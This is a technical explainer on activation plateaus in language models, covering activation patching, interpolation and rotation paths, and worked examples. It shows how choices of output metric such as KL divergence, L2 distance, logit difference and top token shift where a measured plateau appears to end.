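# How the Choice of Output Metric Shapes Measured Plateaus in Activation Space

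## What an activation plateau is and how it is measured

An activation plateau is a region around one of a language model's activations in which changes to that activation have almost no effect on the model's output. Activations are the long vectors of numbers that the model passes through a stack of layers to turn text into a prediction. A researcher can alter one of these vectors partway through and let the remaining layers run on the altered value. Small alterations often leave the prediction nearly unchanged, and then, beyond a certain size, the prediction changes abruptly. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) reported this effect in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and later work has found it in a range of larger models.

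Such a model outputs a list of tens of thousands of probabilities, so "almost no effect" needs a definition. Researchers must choose an output metric, a rule that reduces the difference between two such lists, or between the vectors from which the model computes them, to a single number. This choice can affect both how flat a plateau looks and where it ends.

### From an activation to a prediction

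A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. The models in the plateau experiments are all transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, and each layer then adds two updates to that vector: one from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and one from a feed-forward block (also known as an MLP), which works on each position by itself. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, one layer amounts to two additions:

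x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

The residual stream is the running sum at a token position. In the plateau literature, "activation" usually means the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position.

After the last layer the residual stream holds the final state. Multiplying the final state by the unembedding matrix (most models rescale it first) gives the logits, one score per vocabulary token. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, the final state has 896 entries and there are 151,936 logits. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities,

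probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and the resulting list is the next-token distribution. Plateau experiments mostly alter the activation at the last token position and read the output there too. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives the reason for attending to that position: attention reaches only backwards, so the last position alone has access to the whole text, and its logits determine the next token.

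An experimenter can measure change at any point along this chain, but later points retain less information. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Recording only the most probable token discards the rest of the distribution, including that token's probability. Two runs can therefore have substantially different final states but nearly the same distribution, or different distributions but the same most probable token.

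### Activation patching

The tool for altering an activation in mid-computation is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations during one run of a model with activations saved from another run, and then observing the output. Their example concerns factual recall, and for a single activation it goes like this:

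1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Start a run on "The Colosseum is in".
3. At a chosen layer and position, replace the activation with the saved one from the Louvre run.
4. Let the remaining layers compute their output from the altered vector.
5. Compare that output with the output of an unaltered Colosseum run, for instance by looking at the logits of "Paris" and "Rome".

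The procedure takes two prompts and three forward passes (runs from input to output), including the unaltered run. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to the method for non-experts, gives the same count. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the replaced activation held information that distinguishes the two landmarks. If the output doesn't change, that information was elsewhere.

The problem of choosing an output metric arises in step 5. Heimersheim and Nanda complain that people treat metrics as an afterthought, although the wrong one can mislead, especially in exploratory work. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared several metrics and patching methods and found that these choices could lead to different interpretability results. Both papers are about locating the parts of a network that perform some task. The choice of metric probably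 matters more in plateau research, because a plateau is part of a curve whose vertical axis is the metric.

### Two ways of moving an activation

Ordinary patching swaps in a complete activation from another prompt. A plateau experiment moves away from an activation in small steps and inserts the vector reached at each step. Most of these vectors do not come from any prompt.

One way to choose the steps is interpolation between two prompts. Take "The house was big" and "The house was in", a pair that Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, use as their illustration. The prompts share every token but the last, and since attention reaches only backwards, their activations differ only at the last position. Write A for the activation there in the first prompt and B for the one in the second. The experimenter inserts

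A + α(B − A)

for values of α from 0 to 1. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used 50 evenly spaced values. At α = 0 the patched run reproduces the first prompt's output, and at α = 1 it reproduces the second's.

That last equality depends on the two prompts sharing an opening. Janiak and colleagues also ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. For these pairs, the run at α = 1 has B at the last position, but the earlier positions still come from the first passage. Later attention layers draw on those positions, so the output depends on both prompts and differs from what the second prompt produces on its own.

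A straight line can also pass through unusually short vectors. The midpoint between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is about 71% as long as either. Janiak and colleagues expected most of their straight lines to stay close to the sphere that real activations lie near. To avoid this problem, Shinkle and Heimersheim rotated the direction from A to B and changed the length evenly from A's to B's.

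The other way starts from a single base activation and pushes it in a chosen direction, with no second prompt needed as a destination. Heimersheim and Mendel did this in two modes. In straight mode they added a growing multiple of a direction vector, up to the length of the base activation itself. In sphere mode they rotated the base activation towards the direction at constant length, from 0° all the way to 180°. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, give the formula for the rotation. If a is the base activation, ‖a‖ its length, and u the unit vector along the part of the chosen direction that is perpendicular to a, then the activation after a turn of θ is

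a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u.

Rotating an activation a by an angle θ moves it a straight-line distance of 2‖a‖ sin(θ/2), so a 40° rotation moves it roughly 0.68 of its length. Rotation separates the effect of direction from the effect of size, which a straight push mixes together. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) preferred rotation because they had problems at the far ends of the straight lines they tried first. In some models, a layer does little more to a very long activation than add a constant vector.

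The direction may be random, point towards the activation of another prompt, or be the average difference between two matched sets of sentences, such as "He ran home" in one set and "She ran home" in the other. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 responded much less to random directions drawn evenly from all possible ones than to directions built from random vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations. They adopted the second kind as their standard because, compared with the first, the model would look sensitive to almost any direction.

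### The response curve and its parts

Return to the house. At each step from "big" to "in", Shinkle and Heimersheim recorded the logits and computed a relative distance. If F(X) stands for the output after inserting the vector X, the relative distance is

‖F(X) − F(A)‖ / (‖F(X) − F(A)‖ + ‖F(X) − F(B)‖),

where the double bars denote ordinary Euclidean (L2) length. The value is 0 when the output equals that of "The house was big" and 1 when it equals that of "The house was in". Plotting it against the position along the path gives the response curve.

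If the remaining layers did only linear arithmetic and the path from A to B were straight, the output would move in a straight line at constant speed. The relative distance would then equal α at every step, and the curve would be a diagonal. Some prompt pairs come close to this. For others, the curve stays near 0 for a long stretch, climbs steeply within a few steps, and then stays near 1. The two flat stretches are plateaus, one around each prompt's activation, and the steep part between them is the boundary. Janiak and colleagues saw plateaus in Qwen2-0.5B with a longer version of the same sentence, "The house at the end of the street was", followed by "very" or "in". The curve was nearly straight for a pair of prompts about a dusty book giving off "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust".

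A pushed activation has no known endpoint, so its response curve may have only one plateau, at the left, around the base activation. The plateau's boundary is where the curve starts to rise.

*Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026), a student's thesis proposal, gives a formal definition of a plateau that works in any number of dimensions. It starts with the set of all activations whose outputs lie within a chosen radius r of the base activation's output. The plateau is the connected piece of that set that contains the base activation. A larger r gives a plateau at least as large, so a plateau's size is defined only once r is fixed. Because a neural network is a continuous function, every activation has such a region around it for every r, even in a network with random, untrained weights.

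A plateau in this sense is therefore a discovery only in comparison with what one would expect. Heimersheim and Mendel accordingly claim that perturbing a real activation affects the output less than expected. To set that expectation, they applied the same perturbations to artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones. The curves for artificial activations rose immediately, while those for real activations barely moved until the rotation reached about 40°.

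### Why plateaus interest researchers

A theory about noise first motivated the study of plateaus. Many researchers suspect that networks represent far more features (roughly, properties of the text, each with its own direction in activation space) than an activation has dimensions. This arrangement, called superposition, forces the directions to overlap, which produces small false signals. A network that computes with such features should need to suppress these signals before they accumulate over the layers. Heimersheim and Mendel reasoned that a real activation has on the order of 100 active features out of perhaps 20,000, so a random push mostly spreads a little noise over many inactive ones. If the network suppresses that noise, the result is a plateau.

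In the comments under Heimersheim and Mendel's post, a reader, Lawrence, objected that the results would follow without superposition, from a model that behaves correctly and represents features as directions. Heimersheim agreed that the explanation need not be the theory he had started from, but thought it still required some form of error correction. The cause is still disputed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim favour error correction, but allow that plateaus might instead reflect a learned robustness unrelated to it, or a mechanism that returns stray activations to the lower-dimensional surface on which natural ones lie. Finlayson and colleagues describe the layers as funnelling activations into attracting basins.

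The second attraction is that boundaries might show which distinctions a model makes. If prompts with similar meanings share a plateau and prompts with different meanings have a boundary between them, researchers could find the model's categories by mapping plateaus, without deciding in advance what to look for. Janiak and colleagues suggest that their stable regions, the many-dimensional form of plateaus, correspond to semantic distinctions. Shinkle and Heimersheim say more tentatively that plateaus may offer new methods for finding features if the two are strongly related. This second attraction depends much more on the output metric than the first does, because a boundary between predicted tokens could easily look like a boundary between meanings.

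### What remains to choose after the forward pass

The experimenter chooses the model, the layer and the path before the patched run. Afterwards, the experimenter must make three more choices to draw a conclusion about a plateau from the recorded outputs.

- **Output metric.** A rule D compares the output at step t with the unperturbed output and returns one number, m(t). D might be a distance between final states, or the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.
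- **Normalisation.** The experimenter may plot m(t) as it stands or rescale it. Janiak and colleagues divide by the value at the end of the path and plot m(t)/m(1), while the relative distance in the house example uses the distances to both ends.
- **Threshold.** To say where the plateau ends, one can look for the steepest rise, or fix a level T and report the first t at which m(t) exceeds it. Heimersheim and Mendel used a KL divergence of 0.5 for T. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim set T afresh for each pair of directions and call the crossing point the plateau-breaking angle.

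People tend to group these three under the word "metric", but changing any one of them can shift the reported boundary even if the other two stay fixed. None of these changes requires rerunning the model if the experimenter has saved the relevant outputs. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing many metrics, because each takes little compute compared with a forward pass.

The four main plateau studies use different metrics, although Heimersheim is an author of all of them. They also differ in model and, to a lesser degree, in the layer they perturb. The layer matters because plateaus become more pronounced with more layers between the perturbation and the measurement. Plateau widths from different rows of the table are therefore not directly comparable.

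| Study | Model | Perturbed layer | Output metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heimersheim and Mendel | GPT-2 small | Input to the second layer | KL divergence between next-token distributions; also L2 distance and cosine similarity at a late layer |
| Janiak and colleagues | Qwen2 and OLMo, 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | Output of the first layer | L2 distance between final states |
| Shinkle and Heimersheim | GPT-2 Large | Early layers, varied in some experiments | Relative L2 distance between logits or between later activations |
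| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | Gemma-2-9B, with five other models as replications | Layer 2 by default | L2 distance at the second-to-last layer; cosine distance and KL divergence as checks |

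## A worked example: one path measured in four ways

The plateau studies differ in more than their output metric, so comparing their curves can't isolate the metric's effect. This example instead uses an invented model with a vocabulary of two tokens, where everything but the metric stays fixed and the arithmetic is short enough to check by hand.

### A final state that moves at constant speed

Call the tokens a and b. The final state has two entries, which serve directly as the two logits. As the perturbation grows from t = 0 to t = 1, the final state moves in a straight line at constant speed from (3, −3) to (−1, 1). The logit difference between a and b is then

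g(t) = 6 − 8t.

At the start of the path, the model assigns a much higher probability to a than to b. By the end, b is more probable, but by a smaller margin. The model's final state moves the same distance in every step, so the relative distance equals t throughout and there is no plateau before the softmax.

With two tokens, the softmax gives a the probability 1/(1 + exp(−g)). Write p₀ for this probability at the start and pₜ for its value at position t. The KL divergence from the start, in natural logarithms, is

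KL(t) = p₀ ln(p₀/pₜ) + (1 − p₀) ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − pₜ)).

At t = 0.5, for instance, the logit difference is 2, p₀ is 0.99753 and pₜ is 0.88080. The two terms are

0.99753 × ln(0.99753/0.88080) = 0.12414

0.00247 × ln(0.00247/0.11920) = −0.00958

and their sum is about 0.115. The same calculation at five positions gives this table:

| t | Logit difference | Relative distance | Probability of a | KL from the start | Top token |
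|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.998 | 0 | a |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.011 | a |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.115 | a |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.676 | tie |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 0.119 | 2.105 | b |

The location of the boundary depends on how it is defined. The logit difference and the relative distance have each covered half of their range at t = 0.50. The top token changes from a to b at t = 0.75, and KL reaches half of its final value only at about t = 0.83. A fixed threshold would put the boundary at yet another point.

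The curves also differ in shape. Over the first quarter of the path, the logit difference covers a quarter of its range, while KL covers about half a percent of its range. Someone who plotted only KL would see a flat stretch and then a steep rise, and could reasonably report a plateau. The softmax alone produces that flat stretch. A token that already has nearly all the probability can lose much of its lead in logits before its probability falls noticeably. KL is even flatter at the start because, for small changes, it grows with the square of the change.

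These gaps depend on where the path starts and ends. If the logit difference ran from 6 to −6 instead, b would end up as probable as a was at the start. The top token would then change at 0.50, where the logit difference would also be halfway through its change, and KL would reach half of its final value at about 0.75. The probability of a would stay high, drop steeply around the middle and then stay low. That curve has a plateau at each end and a boundary between them, although the final state still moves at constant speed.

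The choice of base activation also matters. If we follow the original path backwards, from the mild preference for b to the confident prediction of a, the halfway point of the logit difference and the change of top token stay where they were, but the KL boundary moves from 0.83 to about 0.35 on the original scale. KL rises much sooner because the starting distribution is now less confident. A quarter of the way along the reversed path, it is already 0.33, about thirty times its value a quarter of the way along the original path.

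### A final state that jumps

For comparison, let the final state travel along the same line but cross the middle of it abruptly. Replace t in the formula for the logit difference by

s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−20(t − 0.5))),

an S-shaped function that stays close to 0 at first, climbs steeply around t = 0.5 and then stays close to 1. The final state passes through the same points as before, but it now lingers near the two ends. A model that suppressed small perturbations somewhere in its layers would behave like this.

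| t | s(t) | Logit difference | Probability of a | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 6.00 | 0.998 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.119 | 5.05 | 0.994 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 2.00 | 0.881 | 0.115 |
| 0.6 | 0.881 | −1.05 | 0.260 | 1.327 |
| 1 | 1.000 | −2.00 | 0.119 | 2.104 |

The boundaries have moved close together:

| Where the boundary lies | Constant speed | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference or relative distance at half its range | 0.50 | 0.50 |
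| Top token changes | 0.75 | 0.555 |
| KL at half its final value | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Each rule still marks the same point on the line that the final state travels, 50%, 75% or about 83% of the way along, but the final state now moves between these points more quickly. At its steepest, s rises five times as fast as t, so a spread of 0.33 shrinks to 0.08. The steepness of 20 is arbitrary, and doubling it would halve the remaining gaps.

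So the metrics nearly agree only when the final state jumps. A flat KL curve could come from the softmax or from an earlier part of the model, and comparing the metrics gives an experimenter a rough test. If KL starts flat but the distance between final states rises steadily, the softmax is probably responsible for much of the plateau. If all the curves turn at nearly the same place, some earlier part of the model is responsible.

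### What two tokens leave out

In a real vocabulary, tokens other than the top tokens at the two ends can also take the lead. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 open models with 802 copies whose weights or stored attention data had been compressed or otherwise disturbed. For small disturbances, the gap between the two leading tokens changed in proportion to the disturbance and KL in proportion to its square, as in the toy. But sometimes a third token overtook the leader, and the frequency of these changes grew faster than the square root of KL for every model and text collection in that analysis. On an interpolation, a third token could take the lead while the logit difference between a and b still favoured a. Felicio's figures are averages over many text positions and don't include response curves, so they don't show how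 often this happens on a path between two prompts.

Intermediate candidates can also become the top token one after another. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) asked Llama3-8B how many fruits are mentioned in a sentence made up of the word "apple" repeated four times. They then gradually reduced the weight that attention gave to those four tokens, as though each lasted for less than one full word. The most likely answer changed from 4 to 3, then to 2, then to 1, and the probabilities shifted continuously between each answer and the next. Tracking the top token along this path would show all three changes, while tracking the logit difference between "4" and "1" would not show that "3" and "2" each became the top answer in between.

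In the toy, relative distance and logit difference agree perfectly because the final state can move only towards a or b. With a full vocabulary, it can also move in ways that hardly affect the prediction. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the example of a model that divides its probability evenly between "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". Raising one of these two logits by a small ε and lowering the other by ε moves the logits by a squared distance of 2ε² and produces a KL of about ε²/2. Making the same change to two very improbable tokens moves the logits just as far but leaves KL at practically zero.

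Xu also found the opposite case in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. The experiment changed the final state along the 5% of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least, and compared the effect with that of random changes of equal length. These changes moved the logits less than the random ones did but produced, on average, several times as much KL. The results varied a lot across documents, and KL was larger than for the random changes in only 47% to 68% of them, depending on the model. Still, the result matters for the test above because a distance in a real model can stay nearly flat while KL rises, the reverse of what happened in the toy.

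The toy also omits the rescaling of the final state. Xu held the scale fixed for the main measurements and confirmed that the effect persists when the model recomputes it. On a long path, rescaling alone can bend the curve. Take two perpendicular final states of equal length, with a logit difference that changes evenly from 1 to −1 along the straight line between them. The line passes closer to the origin in the middle, so rescaling every state to the same length makes the logit difference change faster in the middle and more slowly near the ends. A quarter of the way along, it has covered about 18% of its range instead of 25%. This flattening is much weaker than the softmax's, but it affects even the logit difference.

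### Real runs under more than one metric

No published study appears to have plotted all four metrics along the same interpolations in a real model. Janiak and colleagues come closest, with plots for three pairs of dissimilar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B that show both the distance between final states and the logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions. For example, the top predictions for the pair about the house at the end of the street are "quiet" and "a". They rescaled the logit difference to run from 0 to 1 and reported that it follows a "similar dynamic" to the distance.

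Both quantities are computed before the softmax, so this is good evidence that the softmax alone doesn't produce the plateaus for these pairs. It is weaker evidence that the choice of metric doesn't matter, because relative distance and logit difference are the two metrics that agree in the toy whether or not the final state jumps, and Janiak and colleagues plotted neither KL nor the top token. They plotted only distance for similar pairs such as "the mist" and "the dust", whose curves were nearly straight. The toy predicts that the metrics disagree most for such pairs. A logit difference might not be defined for them, since near-synonyms often have the same top prediction.

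Heimersheim and Mendel report that the greater robustness of real activations in GPT-2 small shows up in KL, L2 distance and cosine similarity alike. Heimersheim also tested whether the final conversion from activations to probabilities could explain the results. He perturbed the twelfth and last layer instead of the second, which leaves almost nothing but that conversion between the perturbation and the output. The difference between pushing towards another real activation and pushing in a random direction disappeared, which is evidence that the conversion doesn't cause it. The conversion could still contribute to the flat start that both kinds of direction share, which is the part that the softmax produces in the toy.

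Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim included cosine distance and KL as checks when they tested whether a mixture of two feature directions has to go further than either direction alone before the plateau ends. Their measure is an exponent, which equals 2 if only the overall size of the push matters and exceeds 2 if mixtures have to go further. For feature directions built from matched sentences, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across all their variations, including the changes of metric, so the conclusion about mixtures seems robust. The boundary angles could still differ between metrics without changing the exponent, because it is calculated by comparing each mixture's boundary with those of its two component directions under the same metric. For example, if the sine of every boundary angle were larger under KL than under L2 distance by the same factor, the exponent would be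 the same.

The metrics disagree most sharply in *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a study of how models act on an inferred partner's expertise. This was a different kind of experiment, which varied the layer at which an activation was patched and scored the same 48 pairs of patched and unpatched runs in several ways. The overlap between the two runs' five most probable tokens fell gradually, from 0.97 at the first layers to about 0.67 by layer 32. The cosine dissimilarity of last-layer activations was flat at first and rose sharply from layer 8. KL divergence was so small, on the order of 10⁻⁸, that the study left it out of its plots.

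The horizontal axis there is the layer, so none of these curves shows a plateau in the sense used for interpolations. With a KL of 10⁻⁸, no token's probability can change by more than about 0.00007, yet about a third of the top five changed. A model that puts almost all its probability on one token would fit both numbers, because the other four places would go to tokens with tiny probabilities, whose ranks change easily.

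## KL divergence between next-token distributions

Heimersheim and Mendel plotted KL divergence when they reported activation plateaus in 2024. KL compares complete next-token distributions, so it responds to changes that don't alter the top token. It also starts flat in any model for mathematical reasons, so experimenters have to separate that flatness from any the model itself produces.

### Definition and direction

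Let p be the next-token distribution of the unperturbed run and q that of the perturbed run. The KL divergence from p to q is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

Each term weights the change in a token's log-probability by the token's probability before the push. A token that started at one in a million adds almost nothing to KL, even if it falls to one in a billion. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It has no upper limit, because a token that was likely before the push can have an arbitrarily small probability after it.

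KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose a push changes a two-token model's probabilities from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.5 each. KL is about 0.64 with the original distribution first and about 1.61 with the perturbed distribution first, because the token that started at 0.01 now has a probability of 0.5. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) puts the original first, as does the two-token example in the previous section. Heimersheim and Mendel do not specify an order.

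### Why every KL curve starts flat

A short calculation gives the shape of the curve near its start. If a perturbation adds uᵢ to the logit of token i, the softmax turns the old probabilities into

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(uⱼ).

Substituting this into the definition of KL gives an exact formula:

KL(p‖q) = ln Σⱼ pⱼ exp(uⱼ) − Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ.

For small u, we can expand the exponential and the logarithm. The terms proportional to u cancel, leaving

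KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ [Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ)²].

The bracketed term is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability. Adding the same constant to every logit gives a variance of zero, which is correct because this shift leaves the softmax output unchanged.

The logit changes come from a change d in the final state. If W is the unembedding matrix, with one row per token, then u = Wd and

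KL ≈ ½ dᵀGd, where G = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W.

Here ᵀ denotes the transpose, and diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the model rescales the final state before unembedding, d is the change after rescaling. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) derives this form of G, which is the Fisher information matrix of the next-token distribution, a standard measure of how easily neighbouring distributions can be told apart. *FishBack* (2026), a paper on steering models through their activations, describes the same matrix as the covariance of the unembedding rows under the current prediction. A change d therefore affects KL only to the extent that it moves the logits of plausible tokens by different amounts.

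A plateau experiment perturbs an earlier activation, so the change passes through the remaining layers before it reaches the output. Let e be the change to that activation and J the Jacobian (matrix of derivatives) of those layers. For small e, d is approximately Je, so KL is approximately ½ eᵀJᵀGJe. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which uses this formula to trace predictions back to input tokens, shows that the curvature of the layers adds no other second-order term because KL is at its minimum when e = 0. *GIF* (2026) proves the corresponding result for small changes to a model's input vectors and verifies the proof in Lean 4, a proof checker. *GIF* puts the perturbed distribution first in the KL divergence, but the quadratic term is the same in either order.

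Any smooth network, including an untrained one, therefore has a KL curve with zero slope at the start. For small pushes, a push one tenth as long produces about one hundredth of the KL, whereas doubling the push roughly doubles the Euclidean distance. Daniel Lee's blog post (2024) on the GPT-2 experiments reports that, for short pushes, the L2 distance at the last layer grew linearly with the length of the push. Lee considered that distance more predictable than KL.

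The quadratic formula is accurate only near the start. Halfway along the constant-speed path of the two-token example, it gives a KL of about 0.020, while the exact value is 0.115. The formula proves that the curve starts flat, but it can't predict where the plateau ends.

### Confident predictions have longer flat stretches

The matrix G contains the current probabilities, so the flat stretch depends on how confident the model was before the push. With two tokens, the quadratic formula reduces to ½ p(1 − p)x², where p is the probability of the first token and x is the fall in its logit lead over the second. The factor p(1 − p) is largest for an even split and shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain. The last column of this table uses the exact formula.

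| Initial probability of the first token | p(1 − p) | Fall in logit difference that gives a KL of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 2.68 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 4.71 |

If a model starts with a probability of 0.999, its logit difference can fall five times as far as an undecided model's before KL reaches the same level. The quadratic formula would give about 14 for the last entry, because it ignores that KL grows faster as the prediction becomes less certain.

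Xu shows that when all the logits are divided by a large enough number, the prediction becomes nearly uniform and KL becomes proportional to the squared distance between the logits (after subtracting each run's average logit). For a confident prediction, KL can be far from proportional to this squared distance, because it gives most of its weight to a handful of tokens.

Two activations can therefore have KL plateaus of different widths even if the network processes them identically up to the final state, because one may lead to a more confident prediction.

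### KL after the top token has changed

KL can keep rising long after the top token has changed. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the original run assigns token A a probability of 0.99. If a perturbation lowers that probability to 0.01, KL is about 4.50. If a larger perturbation lowers it to 0.001, KL rises to about 6.78. For most purposes these two perturbed predictions are the same, since both give the other token a probability of at least 99%. KL still rises because it depends on how improbable token A has become, and token A's probability can always fall further.

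An interpolation can therefore have a plateau at each end and still produce a KL curve that is flat only on the left. The curve levels off if the final state stops moving, as in the version of the two-token example with a jump. A second flat stretch in KL is good evidence that the output has settled near its new value, but a steady rise doesn't rule this out. Lee and Heimersheim's average curves for GPT-2 typically have one plateau and then a more linear increase.

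A bounded measure avoids the endless rise. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. In the example above, it rises only from 0.637 to 0.661 as the probability of *a* falls from 0.01 to 0.001, so the curve has visibly levelled off.

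A bounded measure can still start flat. For small changes, Jensen-Shannon divergence is about a quarter of KL, so it also starts with zero slope. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) shows that, for small changes, KL in both orders and the Hellinger divergence, which is also bounded, have the same quadratic form up to a constant factor. The square root of any of these divergences is proportional to the size of a small push, so plotting it gives a curve that rises from the start. The curve would still depend on confidence. None of the four main plateau studies used a bounded measure to compare distributions.

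### Real and artificial starting points

Every KL curve starts flat, so the evidence for plateaus has to come from a comparison. Heimersheim and Mendel compared real activations, from ten-token passages of web text, with artificial ones drawn from a matching normal distribution. They pushed both kinds in random directions at layer 1 (counting from zero) of GPT-2 small.

The 40° plateau around real activations counts as a finding because it is much wider than the flat part of the curves for artificial activations. Those curves must also start with zero slope, but their flat part was too short to see on the plot.

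This comparison holds the model, layer and type of push fixed, but not the confidence of the starting prediction. GPT-2 may be more confident after a real passage than after an artificial vector that corresponds to no text. If so, its KL curve would stay flat for longer around real activations even without any suppression of small changes. Going by the two-token table, a drop in initial confidence from 0.99 to 0.5 would cut the tolerated change in logit difference to about a third. The bias could also run the other way if artificial vectors produce more confident predictions than real passages do. Heimersheim and Mendel don't report either group's confidence or match the groups for it.

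A difference in confidence between the two groups could have exaggerated the gap in KL, but it is unlikely to have created the whole effect, because late-layer L2 distance and cosine similarity agree with KL and neither is computed from probabilities. Cosine similarity also ignores differences in vector length between the two groups.

Heimersheim's test at the twelfth layer, where the difference between "real-other" and "random" disappeared, is harder to use here because the post applies those labels to both starting points and directions, and his comment doesn't specify which he meant. Even if he meant starting points, an artificial vector drawn at the twelfth layer may not lead to the same confidence as one drawn at the second layer and processed by ten more. A direct control would pair real and artificial activations whose unperturbed predictions are about equally confident, then compare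 their KL curves. The unperturbed runs already contain the probabilities needed for this pairing.

### Plateaus around synthetic activations

Later in 2024, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues repeated the comparison with more kinds of starting point in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They had perturbed activations right before the unembedding, where no layers remain that could correct an error, and KL still produced a step-like curve. They suspected an artefact of KL or the softmax and used the L2 distance after the last layer instead of KL for their main results.

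Their question was what makes an activation "real" to the model. They built synthetic activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its dictionary entries are called latents. If latents are the parts from which GPT-2 builds its activations, then perhaps any reasonable handful of them would make a convincing one. Giglemiani and colleagues tried two main recipes:

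- The baseline recipe replaced each active latent of a real activation with another that is active about equally often in text, and kept the original strengths.
- The structured recipe also chose latents so that the angles between them and the strongest latent resembled those in the real activation.

They pushed 1,000 activations of each kind towards random vectors and recorded how far each could go before the L2 distance passed 20. Real activations could be pushed the furthest. The structured synthetic ones could be pushed about as far as vectors drawn from the normal distribution, and the baseline ones could be pushed the least.

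The autoencoder's inaccuracy doesn't explain this, because the reconstruction of a real activation still had a plateau when Giglemiani and colleagues used it as the starting point. A sum of latents can therefore have a plateau if the latents come from a real activation, but replacing them with similar ones weakens it. This supports the view that plateaus depend on which features occur together, and it doesn't rely on KL. The evidence comes from only one layer of one small model from 2019.

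In another experiment from the same study, Giglemiani and colleagues compared metrics directly. They started from real activations, moved in a straight line towards various targets, and located the steepest rise of each curve. The table gives the average position of that rise as a percentage of the distance to the target.

| Target | Steepest rise in L2 distance | Steepest rise in KL |
|---|---|---|
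| Another real activation | 52% | 56% |
| Structured synthetic activation | 56% | 62% |
| Baseline synthetic activation | 57% | 62% |
| Vector from the normal distribution | 65% | 72% |

The order of the targets is the same under both metrics, but the boundary is five to seven percentage points later under KL for each target. Giglemiani and colleagues suggest that the output distribution is more robust to noise than the last layer's activations are. A simpler explanation is that the softmax delays the rise in KL when the prediction is confident. Giglemiani and colleagues also describe the KL boundaries as more localised than the L2 ones, but the standard deviations in their tables are larger under KL. For real targets, for example, the standard deviation is 9.1 percentage points under KL and 7.4 under L2.

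### The baseline for directions

The second main result in Heimersheim and Mendel's post was that KL rose sooner when they pushed a real activation towards another real activation than when they pushed it towards an artificial one. They took this as a sign that the model is especially sensitive to its own features, since the difference between two real activations should consist of features. Both pushes start from the same activation, so initial confidence can't explain why KL rose sooner for one of them.

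Lee and Heimersheim found another problem with pushing an activation a towards a target t. Moving along t − a adds some of the target but also subtracts some of the original, so the model may react to losing information about the text rather than to gaining a new feature. They therefore built directions that leave out the original activation, using the difference between two other activations, x₁ − x₂. In one version both were real activations, and in the other both were drawn from the normal distribution.

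They tested these directions at layer 6 of GPT-2 small and averaged KL over about two million positions, from 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens. They moved activations by distances of up to 101; the average distance between two real activations is 81.59. Directions computed by subtracting the original activation raised KL more than directions computed without the subtraction. With the subtraction, real targets still had a larger effect than artificial ones, as Heimersheim and Mendel had found. Without the subtraction, real and artificial targets had almost the same effect. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post saying that he was less confident in its results on directions and that these baseline effects might largely explain them.

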